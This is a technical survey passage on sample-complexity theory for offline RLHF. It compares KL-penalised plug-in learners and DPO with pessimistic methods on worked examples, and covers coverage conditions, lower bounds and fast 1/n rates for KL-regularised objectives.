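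The closed form gives the learned policy at β = 0.1. The safe response has weight 0.5 × e^5 = 74.2, the bad one has 0.005 × e^10 = 110.1, and the other two together have 0.495. Dividing each weight by the total of 184.8 gives the last column. The policy's true expected reward is 0.20, which is 0.30 lower than that of a policy that always gives the safe response.

The learned policy also does worse than π_ref, which earns 0.255. Optimisation has raised the fitted reward from 0.255 to 0.80 but lowered the true reward, which is a small example of overoptimisation. The learned policy has a KL divergence of only 2.7 but a C^π̂ of 71, while the policy that always gives the safe response has a C^π of 2.

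A larger β helps here. The next table shows the loss relative to the safe response on the plain objective, again for the case where neither rare response appears and the fit ranks the wrong one higher.

| Penalty weight β | Bad response, n = 100 | Loss, n = 100 | Bad response, n = 10,000 | Loss, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.50 | 69% | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.30 | 1.5% | 0.01 |
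| 1/ln n | 8% | 0.08 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.19 | 0.01% | 0.19 |

In the third row, β is about 0.22 for n = 100 and 0.11 for n = 10,000.

The penalty formula explains the pattern. The safe response is n times as common as the bad one under π_ref, so the KL penalty for switching to the bad response is β ln n, while the fitted reward rises by 0.5. These are equal at β = 1/(2 ln n), which is about 0.11 for n = 100. Below this value, the bad response is more probable than the safe one, and Huang and colleagues show that the loss stays above a constant for every n. At β = 1, the bad response has little effect, but the policy stays so close to π_ref that it gives the filler response more than a third of the time.

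The choice β = 1/ln n is very nearly the best for this example, and its loss is about 1/(√n + 2). This shrinks at the ordinary statistical rate, which Huang and colleagues also prove for their chi-squared penalty on this example. The four responses alone therefore don't establish the claim, made when they introduce the example, that no β lets DPO do comparably well. For larger β, they rely on a second construction in their appendix.

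### A construction that covers every penalty weight

The appendix adds a second, easier prompt. Both prompts are equally likely and have the same four reference probabilities. On the hard prompt, the rewards are those of the example above. On the easy prompt, the safe response has a small reward of

ζ = ln 2/(2 ln n),

and the other three have 0. The two candidate reward functions agree on the easy prompt, so the learner knows its rewards exactly. The comparison policy always gives the safe response, and its largest ratio to π_ref is only 2.

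If β is at most 1/(2 ln n), the learned policy gives the bad response to the hard prompt so often that its loss averaged over both prompts is at least 1/16.

If β is at least 1/(2 ln n), the loss comes from the easy prompt. Since π_ref gives the safe response half the time, the learned policy gives it with odds of exp(ζ/β) to 1. The exponent is at most ln 2, so the odds are at most 2 to 1, and the policy gives a worthless response at least a third of the time. It therefore loses at least ζ/3 in expected reward on the easy prompt, or ζ/6 on average across prompts. Huang and colleagues state the slightly weaker bound of ln 2/(16 ln n).

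Together, the two cases cover every β above zero and every n of at least 2. The result applies to DPO, with or without an added supervised loss, and to two-stage training with matching classes. The failure occurs with probability at least 6%, again assuming the learner breaks the tie the wrong way.

The bound for larger β is weak at ordinary sample sizes. It is 0.0094 for n = 100 and 0.0047 for n = 10,000, where 1/√n is 0.01. It exceeds 1/√n only beyond roughly 70,000 comparisons. The gap then becomes very large, because halving the bound requires squaring n. A KL-penalised learner would need at least 6 × 10^18 comparisons to guarantee a loss below 0.001 with more than 94% probability on problems of this kind, whereas a method with an error of 1/√n would need about a million.

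The rewards also change with n, so this isn't a single problem on which the learner fails however much data it has. With ζ fixed and β = 1/ln n, the loss on the easy prompt would be ζ/(n^ζ + 1), which goes to zero as n grows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the method to be inconsistent at larger β. They do show that no rule for choosing β from n gives a 1/√n guarantee over all problems with a well-covered comparison policy.

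### Enforcing the penalty with fresh samples

So far we have assumed that the learned policy is the exact optimum for a bounded fitted reward. Song and colleagues study what happens when training doesn't enforce the KL penalty outside the data. Estimating the KL divergence requires sampling from the current policy, which two-stage training does but DPO does not.

Their counterexample has three responses, the third of which π_ref never gives. The DPO likelihood depends on the first two only through the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy can shift any share of its probability to the third response without changing the fit. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the implied rewards have to match the true rewards, not just their differences. Suppose both implied rewards are too low by 0.01. At β = 0.1, this multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905,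 and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. Since π_ref never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

Language models don't normally give any string a probability of exactly zero, so the infinity shouldn't be taken literally. But the same paper has a related construction without zero probabilities. Suppose π_ref gives a response once in 100 million times, and the response's implied reward is too high by 100. The average squared error under π_ref is 0.0001, yet at β = 1 the resulting policy almost always gives this response. This happens because nothing limits the implied reward on responses outside the data.

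The positive result for DPO therefore assumes global coverage, meaning all-policy coverage with no restriction on the policy class. If C is the largest ratio of any policy's probability for a response to π_ref's, then π_ref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. DPO's shortfall on the penalised objective is then of order C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implied reward under π_ref.

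Two-stage training with a bounded reward needs less. The learned policy must do at least as well as π_ref on the fitted penalised objective, and π_ref pays no penalty. The learned policy's penalty therefore can't exceed its gain in fitted reward, which is at most R, so

KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ R/β.

Song and colleagues let rewards range from −R′ to R′ and write this KL bound as 2R′/β. Their guarantee requires coverage only of policies within that KL distance of π_ref, a condition they call local coverage. The shortfall has the same form as before, with the local coefficient in place of the global one.

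Local coverage is never a stronger condition than global coverage, but for a language model its coefficient can still be too large to give a useful guarantee. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the allowed KL divergence is 10. Within that limit, a policy can assign probability 0.9% to a string whose reference probability is 10^(−470), a ratio of about 10^468. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local coefficient can be exponentially large. For an exact optimiser, the bound of exp(R/β) is far smaller because it uses the form of the solution and not just its KL divergence.

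The separation between the two methods also depends on bounding the reward in two-stage training but not in DPO. If the DPO policy class contained only policies whose implied rewards lie between 0 and R, and it matched the reward class, both methods would return the same policy. Song and colleagues justify the difference on practical grounds, since a developer can easily clip or normalise the output of a reward network, while DPO has no natural equivalent for responses absent from its training data. They also concede that two-stage training would fail on their three-response example if its fitted reward could grow without limit.

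*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) supports the argument about fresh samples with different reasoning. When responses come from the current policy, part of the loss in DPO-type methods has the same gradient as the KL penalty. On fixed data, that term instead raises the weight of responses outside the reference distribution, and does so more strongly the further the policy has drifted.

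Song and colleagues tested HyPO, a remedy that adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on fresh, unlabelled samples. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the divergence fell from 45 to 27. HyPO still did worse than full two-stage training, so the penalty probably isn't the whole explanation. Even a divergence of 27 implies an average ratio of at least exp(27), or more than 10^11, so ratio-based bounds can't explain the improvement.

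Shifting probability to responses outside the data can be correct. In a synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues gave 100 responses 16 shared features and collected comparisons on only 50 of them. Both DPO and two-stage training raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses that were. With 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses without any evidence that they were good. The KL penalty does not distinguish between these cases, because it depends on how rare a response is and not on whether the data determine its reward.

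### What the penalty does guarantee

The case for the KL penalty is much better when β stays fixed and the penalised objective is the standard of success. The comparison policy is then π_β, which obeys the same ratio bound as the learned policy, so the two-term bound from the previous section becomes

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ 2√(exp(R/β) · s²).

For a fixed β, the exponential is a constant, and the shortfall goes to zero as the data grow. With R = 1 and s² = 0.0001, the bound is 0.033 at β = 1 and 0.054 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it is about 3, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.054 would take about 3,000 times the data needed at β = 0.5.

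This standard also removes half of the construction in the appendix of Huang and colleagues. For larger β, their lower bound comes entirely from the easy prompt, where the learner knows the reward exactly and returns the penalised optimum, so its shortfall on the penalised objective is zero. Its loss on the plain objective comes from the penalty itself, not from extrapolation.

In the four-response example with n = 100 and β = 1, the learned policy similarly scores 0.19 below the safe response on the plain objective but is within 0.006 of the optimum on the penalised one. At β = 0.1, it falls 0.60 short of the penalised optimum, so the policy can fail on the penalised objective too. Raising n to 10,000 at the same β reduces the shortfall to 0.015. The odds of the bad response against the safe one are exp(1/(2β))/n, so the shortfall becomes small once n is well above exp(1/(2β)), which is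 about 150 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.05.

Song and colleagues conjecture that two-stage training with a KL penalty can't achieve a meaningful guarantee from coverage of the optimal policy alone. Ji and colleagues describe such coverage as necessary and sufficient for learning on the penalised objective, but this concerns what some algorithm can achieve, not what every plug-in method can. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* does prove a positive result for the plug-in method, with a factor of exp(1/β) that the paper suggests may be unnecessary. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) argues that the penalty alone can stabilise offline learning, though in multiplayer games.

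How much this helps depends on R/β. If judges are consistent enough that R is about 5, the factor exp(R/β) is about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.1. Raising β to 2.5 would reduce it to 7.4, but would also keep the policy much closer to π_ref, including on prompts where a better response is clear from the data.

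## Pessimism by subtracting uncertainty from the reward

A KL penalty charges a policy for using rare responses, whether or not the data determine how good they are. A pessimistic learner charges for the uncertainty itself. It gives every response a width w(a), a margin of error large enough that

|r̂(a) − r(a)| ≤ w(a) for all responses at once

with probability at least 1 − δ. It then replaces the fitted reward with a lower confidence bound,

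r_low(a) = r̂(a) − w(a),

and looks for the policy that maximises r_low, with or without a KL penalty. Whenever the widths hold, r_low is nowhere above the true reward. The argument is simplest when the data contain noisy numerical rewards. Comparisons need one addition, a baseline.

### Why the overestimate drops out

Let J_low(π) be the average of r_low under π. The shortfall from a comparison policy π splits into the same three brackets as for a plug-in method, with r_low in place of r̂:

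J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − J_low(π)] + [J_low(π) − J_low(π̂)] + [J_low(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The last bracket, the learner's overestimate of its own policy, can't be positive, because r_low is at most r on every response, including whichever ones the optimisation has picked out. The middle bracket can't be positive either, because π̂ maximises J_low. That leaves the first bracket. On each response, r − r_low = (r − r̂) + w ≤ 2w, so

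J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 × (average of w(a) under π).

For a plug-in method, only the last bracket required all-policy coverage. Xiong and colleagues add that this bracket is awkward to bound directly because r̂ and π̂ depend on the same data. Under pessimism, the learned policy no longer appears on the right-hand side of the inequality, so only the comparison policy needs good coverage. The algorithm doesn't need that policy as an input, because the inequality holds for every π simultaneously.

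The same bound holds for the penalised objective if the learner maximises J_low minus the KL penalty, because the penalty cancels as it did for the plug-in method.

Larger widths are safer, but they also increase the first bracket. For example, subtracting a million from the reward of every uncommon response would keep the last bracket negative, but it would make the first bracket enormous for a comparison policy that uses those responses.

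To get a rate, take one prompt with A possible responses. The mean of N(a) noisy rewards has a width of √(c/N(a)), where c depends on the noise and on log(A/δ). Since N(a) is about n·π_ref(a), the average width under π is about

√(c/n) · Σ π(a)/√π_ref(a) ≤ √(c·A·C^π/n),

by Cauchy–Schwarz, with C^π the average ratio. The shortfall is at most twice this, so it shrinks like 1/√n under single-policy coverage. Ji and colleagues prove this rate on the penalised objective when β is small, with the number of prompts as a further factor and the largest ratio in place of the average one. A larger β permits a faster rate, which takes a sharper proof.

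### Three responses, one of them seen once

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 numerical rewards for a single prompt, spread very unevenly over three responses. Let π_ref equal the observed response frequencies and β = 0.05. For noise with tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution, Ji and colleagues use the width √(4·ln(2SA/δ)/N). With S = 1 prompt, A = 3 responses and δ = 0.05, this is √(4·ln(120)/N).

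| Response | Times seen | Mean reward | Width | Lower bound | Plug-in policy | Pessimistic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 19.5% | 99.8% |
| Uncommon | 99 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| Rare | 1 | 1.00 | 4.38 | −3.38 | 64.6% | under 0.001% |

Both policies come from the closed form. The plug-in policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(mean/0.05), which gives weights of about 146,000 for the common response, 119,000 for the uncommon one and 485,000 for the rare one. It therefore puts 65% of its probability on the rare response, which appears only once in the data. The pessimistic policy uses exp(lower bound/0.05) instead, which gives weights of about 7,900 for the common response, 18 for the uncommon one and almost 0 for the rare one. The rare response's weight would still be negligible if the learner raised its lower bound to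 0, the lowest possible reward on a 0-to-1 scale.

Suppose the true rewards of the common and uncommon responses equal their means, and the rare response has a true reward of 0.2. The plug-in policy then earns 0.36, while the pessimistic policy earns 0.60 and π_ref earns 0.61. If the rare response's true reward is instead 1, the plug-in policy earns 0.87, which is 0.27 more than the pessimistic policy. The plug-in policy earns more than the pessimistic one whenever the rare response's true reward is above about 0.58. Pessimism limits the loss when the single observation was a fluke, a possibility the learner cannot rule out.

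Pessimism has a less dramatic drawback for the uncommon response. The pessimistic policy almost never gives it, even though it has 99 observations and a higher mean than the common response. If its true reward is 0.70, always giving it would earn 0.10 more. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that the pessimistic policy scores at most 2 × 0.44 = 0.88 below a policy that always gives the uncommon response, measured on the penalised objective. The bound is 0.29 for a policy that always gives the common response. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 8,500 observations across all responses for the common response, 77,000 for the uncommon one and 7.7 million for the rare one.

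How much the learner gives up also depends on how tight the widths are. If every observed reward lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality allows widths of √(ln(120)/(2N)), about a third as large. The uncommon response then has a lower bound of 0.54 and the common one 0.55, so the pessimistic policy gives the uncommon response 9% of the time instead of 0.2%.

### From logged rewards to comparisons

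Pessimism came to preference learning from offline reinforcement learning, where the data record actions and their numerical rewards. The sources that Xiong and colleagues cite for it include two 2021 papers, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* by Jin, Yang and Wang, and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* by Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues. Ji and colleagues follow Rashidinejad's paper in studying problems where the data cover the optimal policy but not necessarily any other. Zhu and Jiao, who both worked on Rashidinejad's paper, then joined Jordan in applying pessimism to human comparisons in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023).

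Comparisons don't identify the overall level of the reward, so no finite width can hold for r(a) by itself. A finite width can hold for the reward of a response relative to some baseline, because the data can identify that difference.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them give information only about the weight of the second feature. The reward of (1, 1) also depends on the weight of the first feature, so the width for that reward is unlimited. The difference between the two rewards is the weight of the second feature, which the comparisons measure well.

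Changing the baseline can affect the choice of policy, unlike adding a constant to the fitted reward. The new baseline changes the uncertainty width by a different amount for each response, so it can reorder the responses' lower bounds.

### The algorithm for linear rewards

For a linear reward θ·φ(a) with d features, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues first fits the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood. It then measures how much the data say about each combination of features with a matrix M, the average of xxᵀ over the dataset, where x is the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. (For pairs from π_ref, M is about twice the feature covariance Σ used earlier.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the set of all θ′ satisfying

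(θ′ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ′ − θ̂) ≤ f², where f = K·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

Here K is an unspecified constant and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences. The set is narrower in directions that more comparisons have tested. If the data leave some direction untested, M has no inverse, so the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to M, which requires a slightly larger f.

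The algorithm scores each policy by its worst value within the set. Let u be the policy's average features, over prompts and responses, minus a baseline vector v. Cauchy–Schwarz gives the worst case explicitly:

score(π) = θ̂·u − f·√(uᵀM⁻¹u).

The algorithm outputs the policy with the highest score. By the three-bracket argument, this policy falls short of any comparison policy on the plain objective by at most 2f·√(uᵀM⁻¹u), where u is now computed for the comparison policy. The square root is the coverage term. The bound shrinks like √(d/n) because f does. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, the coverage term times √(d/n), for problems with more than six features and enough data.

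A response can be much rarer than others under π_ref without having a much larger coverage term. In the earlier example of correct and clear responses, the response that is both has a probability of only 1 in 10,000 under π_ref. With the average features under π_ref as the baseline, its coverage term is 2 and that of each of the three common responses is 1, so its width is only twice theirs. The KL penalty for a policy that always gives that response would be 9.2β.

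### An instance where maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses on which maximum likelihood keeps failing as the data grow. The responses differ in two features, which the paper leaves abstract. We can think of the first as a joke, which the judges dislike (weight −1), and the second as a worked example, which they like slightly (weight 0.1). The dataset compares "joke and example" with "joke only" n − 1 times, and "joke only" with "plain" once.

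| Response | Features | True reward | Width with "plain" as baseline | Width with "joke only" as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke and example | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about f√n | about f |
| Joke only | (1, 0) | −1 | about f√n | 0 |
| Plain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | about f√n |
| Example only | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about f | about f√n |

The whole estimate of how judges feel about jokes rests on one label. "Joke only" is worse than "plain" by 1, but it still wins that comparison with a probability of 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood fits a positive weight to jokes, and the plug-in policy tells a joke. It then loses at least 1 compared with "example only". Further comparisons between the two joking responses can't correct the mistake, so the expected shortfall stays above 0.1. (The theorem states this for every n above 1, although its proof assumes n above 500.)

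When the paper's calculation sets v = 0, it in effect takes "plain" as the baseline, so "plain" scores exactly 0. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the widths of about f√n never shrink. If the confidence set contains the true weights, neither joking response can score above its true reward, so both score −0.9 or less. "Example only" has a fitted reward near 0.1 and a width near f, so its score turns positive once f falls below about 0.1. The pessimistic learner starts with "plain", at a loss of 0.1, and moves to "example only" when it has enough data.

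The result depends heavily on the baseline. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data, which here belongs to "joke only". Relative to that baseline, the widths for both responses without a joke never shrink. The single label could be wrong, so a 95% confidence set can't exclude the possibility that "plain" is worse than "joke only". With enough data, the learner settles on "joke and example" and loses 1.0 every time, whereas maximum likelihood loses that much only about 27% of the time.

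This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coverage term of "example only" relative to "joke only" grows like √n, which makes the guarantee vacuous. One label isn't enough to tell whether jokes are good or bad. The baseline determines what the learner falls back on when the data are inconclusive, and in this problem "plain" happened to be a good choice.

### General reward classes

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of linearity. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, needs no formula for a width. It keeps every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the best one, and returns the policy that maximises

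the smallest value, over the remaining candidates r′, of J_r′(π) − J_r′(μ).

Here J_r′ is the expected reward if r′ were the true reward function, and μ is a baseline distribution over responses. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting μ to the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each comparison, which is π_ref in the standard description of the data.

For N candidates, a slack of ζ = log(N/δ) keeps the true reward in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument is like the one for the maximum-likelihood bound. The ratio of a wrong candidate's likelihood to the true reward's likelihood averages 1, so it reaches N/δ with probability at most δ/N. Across all N candidates, the probability that any log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by more than log(N/δ) is therefore at most δ. For 100 candidates and δ = 1%, the slack is 9.2, regardless of dataset size.

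The slack also admits some wrong candidates, but only good approximations. Repeating the Hellinger calculation with the slack included shows that every remaining candidate satisfies

s² ≤ 3 log(N/δ)/(σ′(R)²n),

except with a further probability of at most δ. This is only 50% larger than the earlier bound for the maximum-likelihood fit alone.

Because the truth is in the set, a policy's score never exceeds its true advantage over μ, and the overestimate drops out again. What remains is the error of the least favourable candidate on the comparison policy. Zhan and colleagues measure coverage by the largest possible ratio, over all candidates, between that error and the candidate's typical error s on the data. With μ = π_ref, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds this ratio by √C^π, which gives

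J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^π · s²).

This bound is the two-term bound for plug-in methods with the learned policy's term removed. With 100 candidates, R = 1, δ = 1% and 10,000 comparisons, s² is at most 0.072, and the guarantee for a comparison policy with C^π = 4 is 0.53. Reducing that guarantee to 0.05 would take about 1.1 million comparisons.

If the comparison policy is π_ref, the remaining error is zero, because every candidate reward gives π_ref an advantage of zero over itself. The learned policy is then at least as good as π_ref on the plain objective, even if the data cover other policies poorly, provided the true reward is among the candidates. In the four-response example of Huang and colleagues, both candidate rewards remain when the data contain neither rare response. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 under both, and no policy has a higher worst-case reward, so FREEHAND's policy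 has a true reward of at least 0.5, compared with 0.20 for the plug-in policy at β = 0.1.

For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues recover the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. Their exponential factor depends on the actual range of the reward, which can be smaller than the product of the feature and weight bounds that Zhu and colleagues use. Their general theorem is also an advance for nonlinear rewards, because the error bound Zhu and colleagues give for smooth nonlinear rewards includes a curvature term that remains however much data is collected.

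These theorems require coverage of whole responses, and Zhan and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when judges compare whole responses. The offline reinforcement-learning literature often uses a weaker condition that limits the ratio at each step separately. If a language model is 1.1 times as likely as π_ref to produce each token of a 100-token response, it is nearly 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole response. For any limit above 1 on the per-step ratio, there are problems on which every algorithm's expected shortfall stays above a fixed positive amount however much data it has, even if the reward is a sum over steps. If the largest ratio for whole responses is C, the unavoidable shortfall is of order √((C − 1)/n) once n is large.

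FREEHAND is more a statistical result than a practical method. Zhan and colleagues note that finding the best worst-case policy is computationally hard in general, and they suggest replacing the constraint on the candidates with a penalty in the objective. Later work on worst-case reward training develops this idea. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes ensuring enough conservatism as a primary challenge for the field.

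### Pessimism about a response or about a policy

The three-response table uses pointwise lower bounds, one for each response. The algorithms of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues instead take the worst case for a whole policy's average reward. Xiong and colleagues analyse both kinds of bound on the penalised objective, for linear rewards with a baseline vector v. They write the penalty weight as η and use β for the multiplier on the uncertainty.

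In the policy-level version, the learner maximises the fitted reward minus the KL penalty minus f·√(uᵀM⁻¹u), with u defined as before. The shortfall on the penalised objective is then at most 2f·√(uᵀM⁻¹u) for the comparison policy. In the pointwise version, each response has the width

w(a) = f·√((φ(a) − v)ᵀM⁻¹(φ(a) − v)),

and the learned policy is π_ref · exp((r̂ − w)/β)/Z. Its shortfall is at most

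2 × (average of w(a) under π) − β KL(π‖π̂).

The extra negative term comes from the middle bracket. Since π̂ exactly maximises the penalised objective for r_low, that bracket equals −β KL(π‖π̂), by the identity for the shortfall from a penalised optimum. The basic proof uses only that the bracket is at most zero.

The policy-level guarantee is still tighter in its uncertainty term, because averaging the features before measuring the uncertainty allows errors to cancel. In Huang and colleagues' example, one of the two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data don't show which. A policy that gives each response half the time is worth 0.5 either way. Policy-level pessimism scores this policy at 0.5, the same as the safe response. Pointwise pessimism scores each rare response at 0, so it also scores the mixture at 0.

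The reference model is the most important case. If v is the average of the features under π_ref, then u is zero for π_ref, and so is the policy-level bound. The learned policy is therefore at least as good as π_ref on the penalised objective. It is also at least as good on the plain objective, since the penalty is zero for π_ref. Pointwise pessimism does not guarantee this. In the three-response table, the pointwise policy's average reward was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for π_ref, because it moved away from the uncommon response, which was slightly better.

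Pointwise pessimism is much easier to use, however. Its output is an ordinary reward function, so a developer can pass r̂ − w to the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as before. Xiong and colleagues also derive a version of DPO from it. Solving the closed form for the fitted reward now gives r̂(a) = w(a) + β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z, and the label probability becomes

P(a beats b) = σ( β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) + w(a) − w(b) ).

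The difference in widths acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. Suppose the reward gap estimated from the labels is 1 in favor of a, with widths of 0.6 for a and 0.1 for b. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO raises the odds of a over b by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The pessimistic version raises them by a factor of e^5, or about 150, because it subtracts the 0.5 difference in widths from the gap as possible error.

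None of these formulas gives a width for a reward model that is a neural network whose layers are all trained. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable in that case and point to heuristics from offline reinforcement learning. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is another substitute. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that keeping the policy close to the original model during training can play the role of pessimism. A later lower bound by Huang and colleagues counts against that suggestion for the KL penalty on the plain objective, since no choice of β gives the 1/√n guarantee that an explicit width provides.

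## Why the KL-penalised objective can be learned at a faster rate

The pessimism proofs above give a shortfall of order 1/√n on both objectives because the KL penalty cancels out of the proofs. For linear rewards, Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that the bound of Xiong and colleagues can't shrink faster than 1/√n, however good the coverage is, unless the comparison policy's average features equal the baseline. A proof that keeps the penalty gives a shortfall of order 1/n for the same kind of pessimistic learner, so the slower rate comes from the proof rather than the algorithm.

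### Why reward errors enter squared

The argument is simplest for noisy numerical rewards, where the error in the fitted reward is e(a) = r̂(a) − r(a). A learner that maximises r̂ minus the KL penalty returns a policy that differs from the optimum π_β only through this error:

π̂(a) = π_β(a) exp(e(a)/β) / (average of exp(e/β) under π_β).

Substituting this into the earlier identity, by which the shortfall equals β KL(π̂‖π_β), gives

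J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) = (average of e under π̂) − β log(average of exp(e/β) under π_β).

If the errors are small compared with β, we can expand the exponentials. The terms linear in e cancel, and what remains is approximately

(variance of e under π_β) / (2β).

So the shortfall depends on the square of the error. In the two-response example with rewards 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, overestimating the reward gap by 0.1 lowers the penalised objective by 0.00095. Overestimating the gap by 0.2 lowers the objective by 0.0037, nearly four times as much.

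Without the KL penalty, the loss can be proportional to the estimation error. The learner always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, so an error e slightly larger than the true gap between two responses can make it switch completely to the worse one and lose the whole gap. With a KL penalty of strength β, the same error changes the log-odds between the responses by only e/β. When this change is small, the policy stays near the maximum of a smooth objective, so the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

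Since the average squared error shrinks like 1/n, the shortfall should shrink like 1/(βn), giving a sample complexity of order 1/(βε). But the approximation takes the variance under π_β, and it holds only when the errors are small compared with β. The errors may not be that small on responses that rarely appear in the data.

### An exact version, and the coverage it requires

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, found a version that holds for errors of any size. The rewards r + t·e move from the true reward at t = 0 to the fitted one at t = 1. We write π_t for the penalised optimum under the reward r + t·e, so π_0 = π_β and π_1 = π̂, and E_t and Var_t for the mean and variance under π_t.

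The shortfall of π_t is

L(t) = t·E_t[e] − β log E_0[exp(te/β)].

As t increases, π_t puts more weight on responses with larger errors, and E_t[e] rises at the rate Var_t(e)/β. The derivative of the second term is −E_t[e], which cancels the derivative of the factor t in the first. This leaves

L′(t) = t·Var_t(e)/β.

Since L(0) = 0, the mean value theorem says that L(1) equals L′(γ) for some γ between 0 and 1. A variance is at most the average square, so

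J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E_γ[e²].

The difficulty is that γ is unknown, so the squared error has to be small under every policy on the path from π_β to π̂. The simplest way to ensure this is to assume coverage of everything. If D² is the largest value of the measure D²(x, a) over all prompts and responses, the squared error on any response is at most D² times the average squared error under π_ref, which is of order log N/n. The shortfall is then of order D² log N/(βn), and the sample complexity is of order

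D² log N/(βε).

Zhao, Ji and colleagues adapted this offline result from one for a two-stage algorithm, in which people judge new responses in the second stage. The first stage collects about D² log N/β² judgements on responses from π_ref, enough to bring the reward error below about β everywhere. Every policy on the path then gives each response at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as the policy learned in the first stage does. The second stage collects about log N/(βε) judgements on that learned policy's responses, which makes the reward error small on the responses that policies on the path are likely to give.

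With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring log N and constants, the two-stage method needs 10,000 + 10,000 judgements. The offline version needs 1,000,000, because the coverage coefficient multiplies 1/(βε) instead of appearing only in a separate, added term. If the judgements are comparisons and rewards range up to R, the number needed in each stage is also multiplied by e^R.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues believed theirs was the first 1/ε bound for KL-penalised contextual bandits, although Ji and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Tiapkin and colleagues with an earlier fast rate in a related exploration problem. The 2024 paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall of ε with fewer than about

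log N · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}

data points, for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256. This matches the upper bound in its dependence on ε and β, but it contains no coverage coefficient. It left open whether an offline learner really needs all-policy coverage for the fast rate.

### How pessimism moves the error to the optimal policy

Zhao, Ji and colleagues showed that it doesn't. Their algorithm uses the pointwise pessimism described above, replacing r̂ with r_low. When the widths hold, the error e = r_low − r is never positive, which fixes the direction in which the average squared error changes along the path.

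The rate of change is

(1/β) · (E_t[e³] − E_t[e²]·E_t[e]).

This cannot be positive, because any random quantity X that is never above zero satisfies

E[X³] ≤ E[X²]·E[X].

Substituting Y = −X turns the inequality into E[Y³] ≥ E[Y²]·E[Y]. Jensen's inequality gives E[Y³] ≥ E[Y²]^(3/2) and √E[Y²] ≥ E[Y]. Multiplying the second of these by E[Y²] gives E[Y²]^(3/2) ≥ E[Y²]·E[Y], which combines with the first to prove the result.

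The intuition is that moving from the true reward to a pessimistic one takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors, since those are the ones it underrates most. The average squared error therefore falls along the path, and its largest value is at π_β:

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E_0[e²] ≤ (4/β) · (average of w² under π_β).

Only the optimal policy needs good coverage now. The second inequality holds because r_low is below the true reward by at most 2w.

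The earlier example of three responses, one of them seen once, shows how much the sign matters. Suppose β = 0.05, the rare response has a true reward of 0.2 but its single observed reward is 1, and the mean rewards of the other two are estimated exactly.

| Learner | Average squared error under π_β | Average squared error under the learned policy | Shortfall on the penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
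| Plug-in | 0.0000001 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Pessimistic | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

The plug-in estimate is almost perfect on responses from π_β. But it overestimates one response, so optimisation increases that response's probability until the error dominates. The pessimistic estimate is much less accurate under π_β because it subtracts confidence widths, but its error becomes smaller under the learned policy.

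The fast bound still isn't always useful. Here it is 0.099/0.05, or about 2, while the actual shortfall is 0.029. The bound is useful when the widths are small compared with β.

### The upper bound in D²

For a general reward class, each width is a common margin of error multiplied by D(x, a), so the average of w² is the squared margin times the average of D² under π_β. The squared margin is of order log N/n. The sample complexity is therefore of order

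D² log N/(βε),

as before, except that D² is now an average over the optimal policy's responses and not a maximum over all of them.

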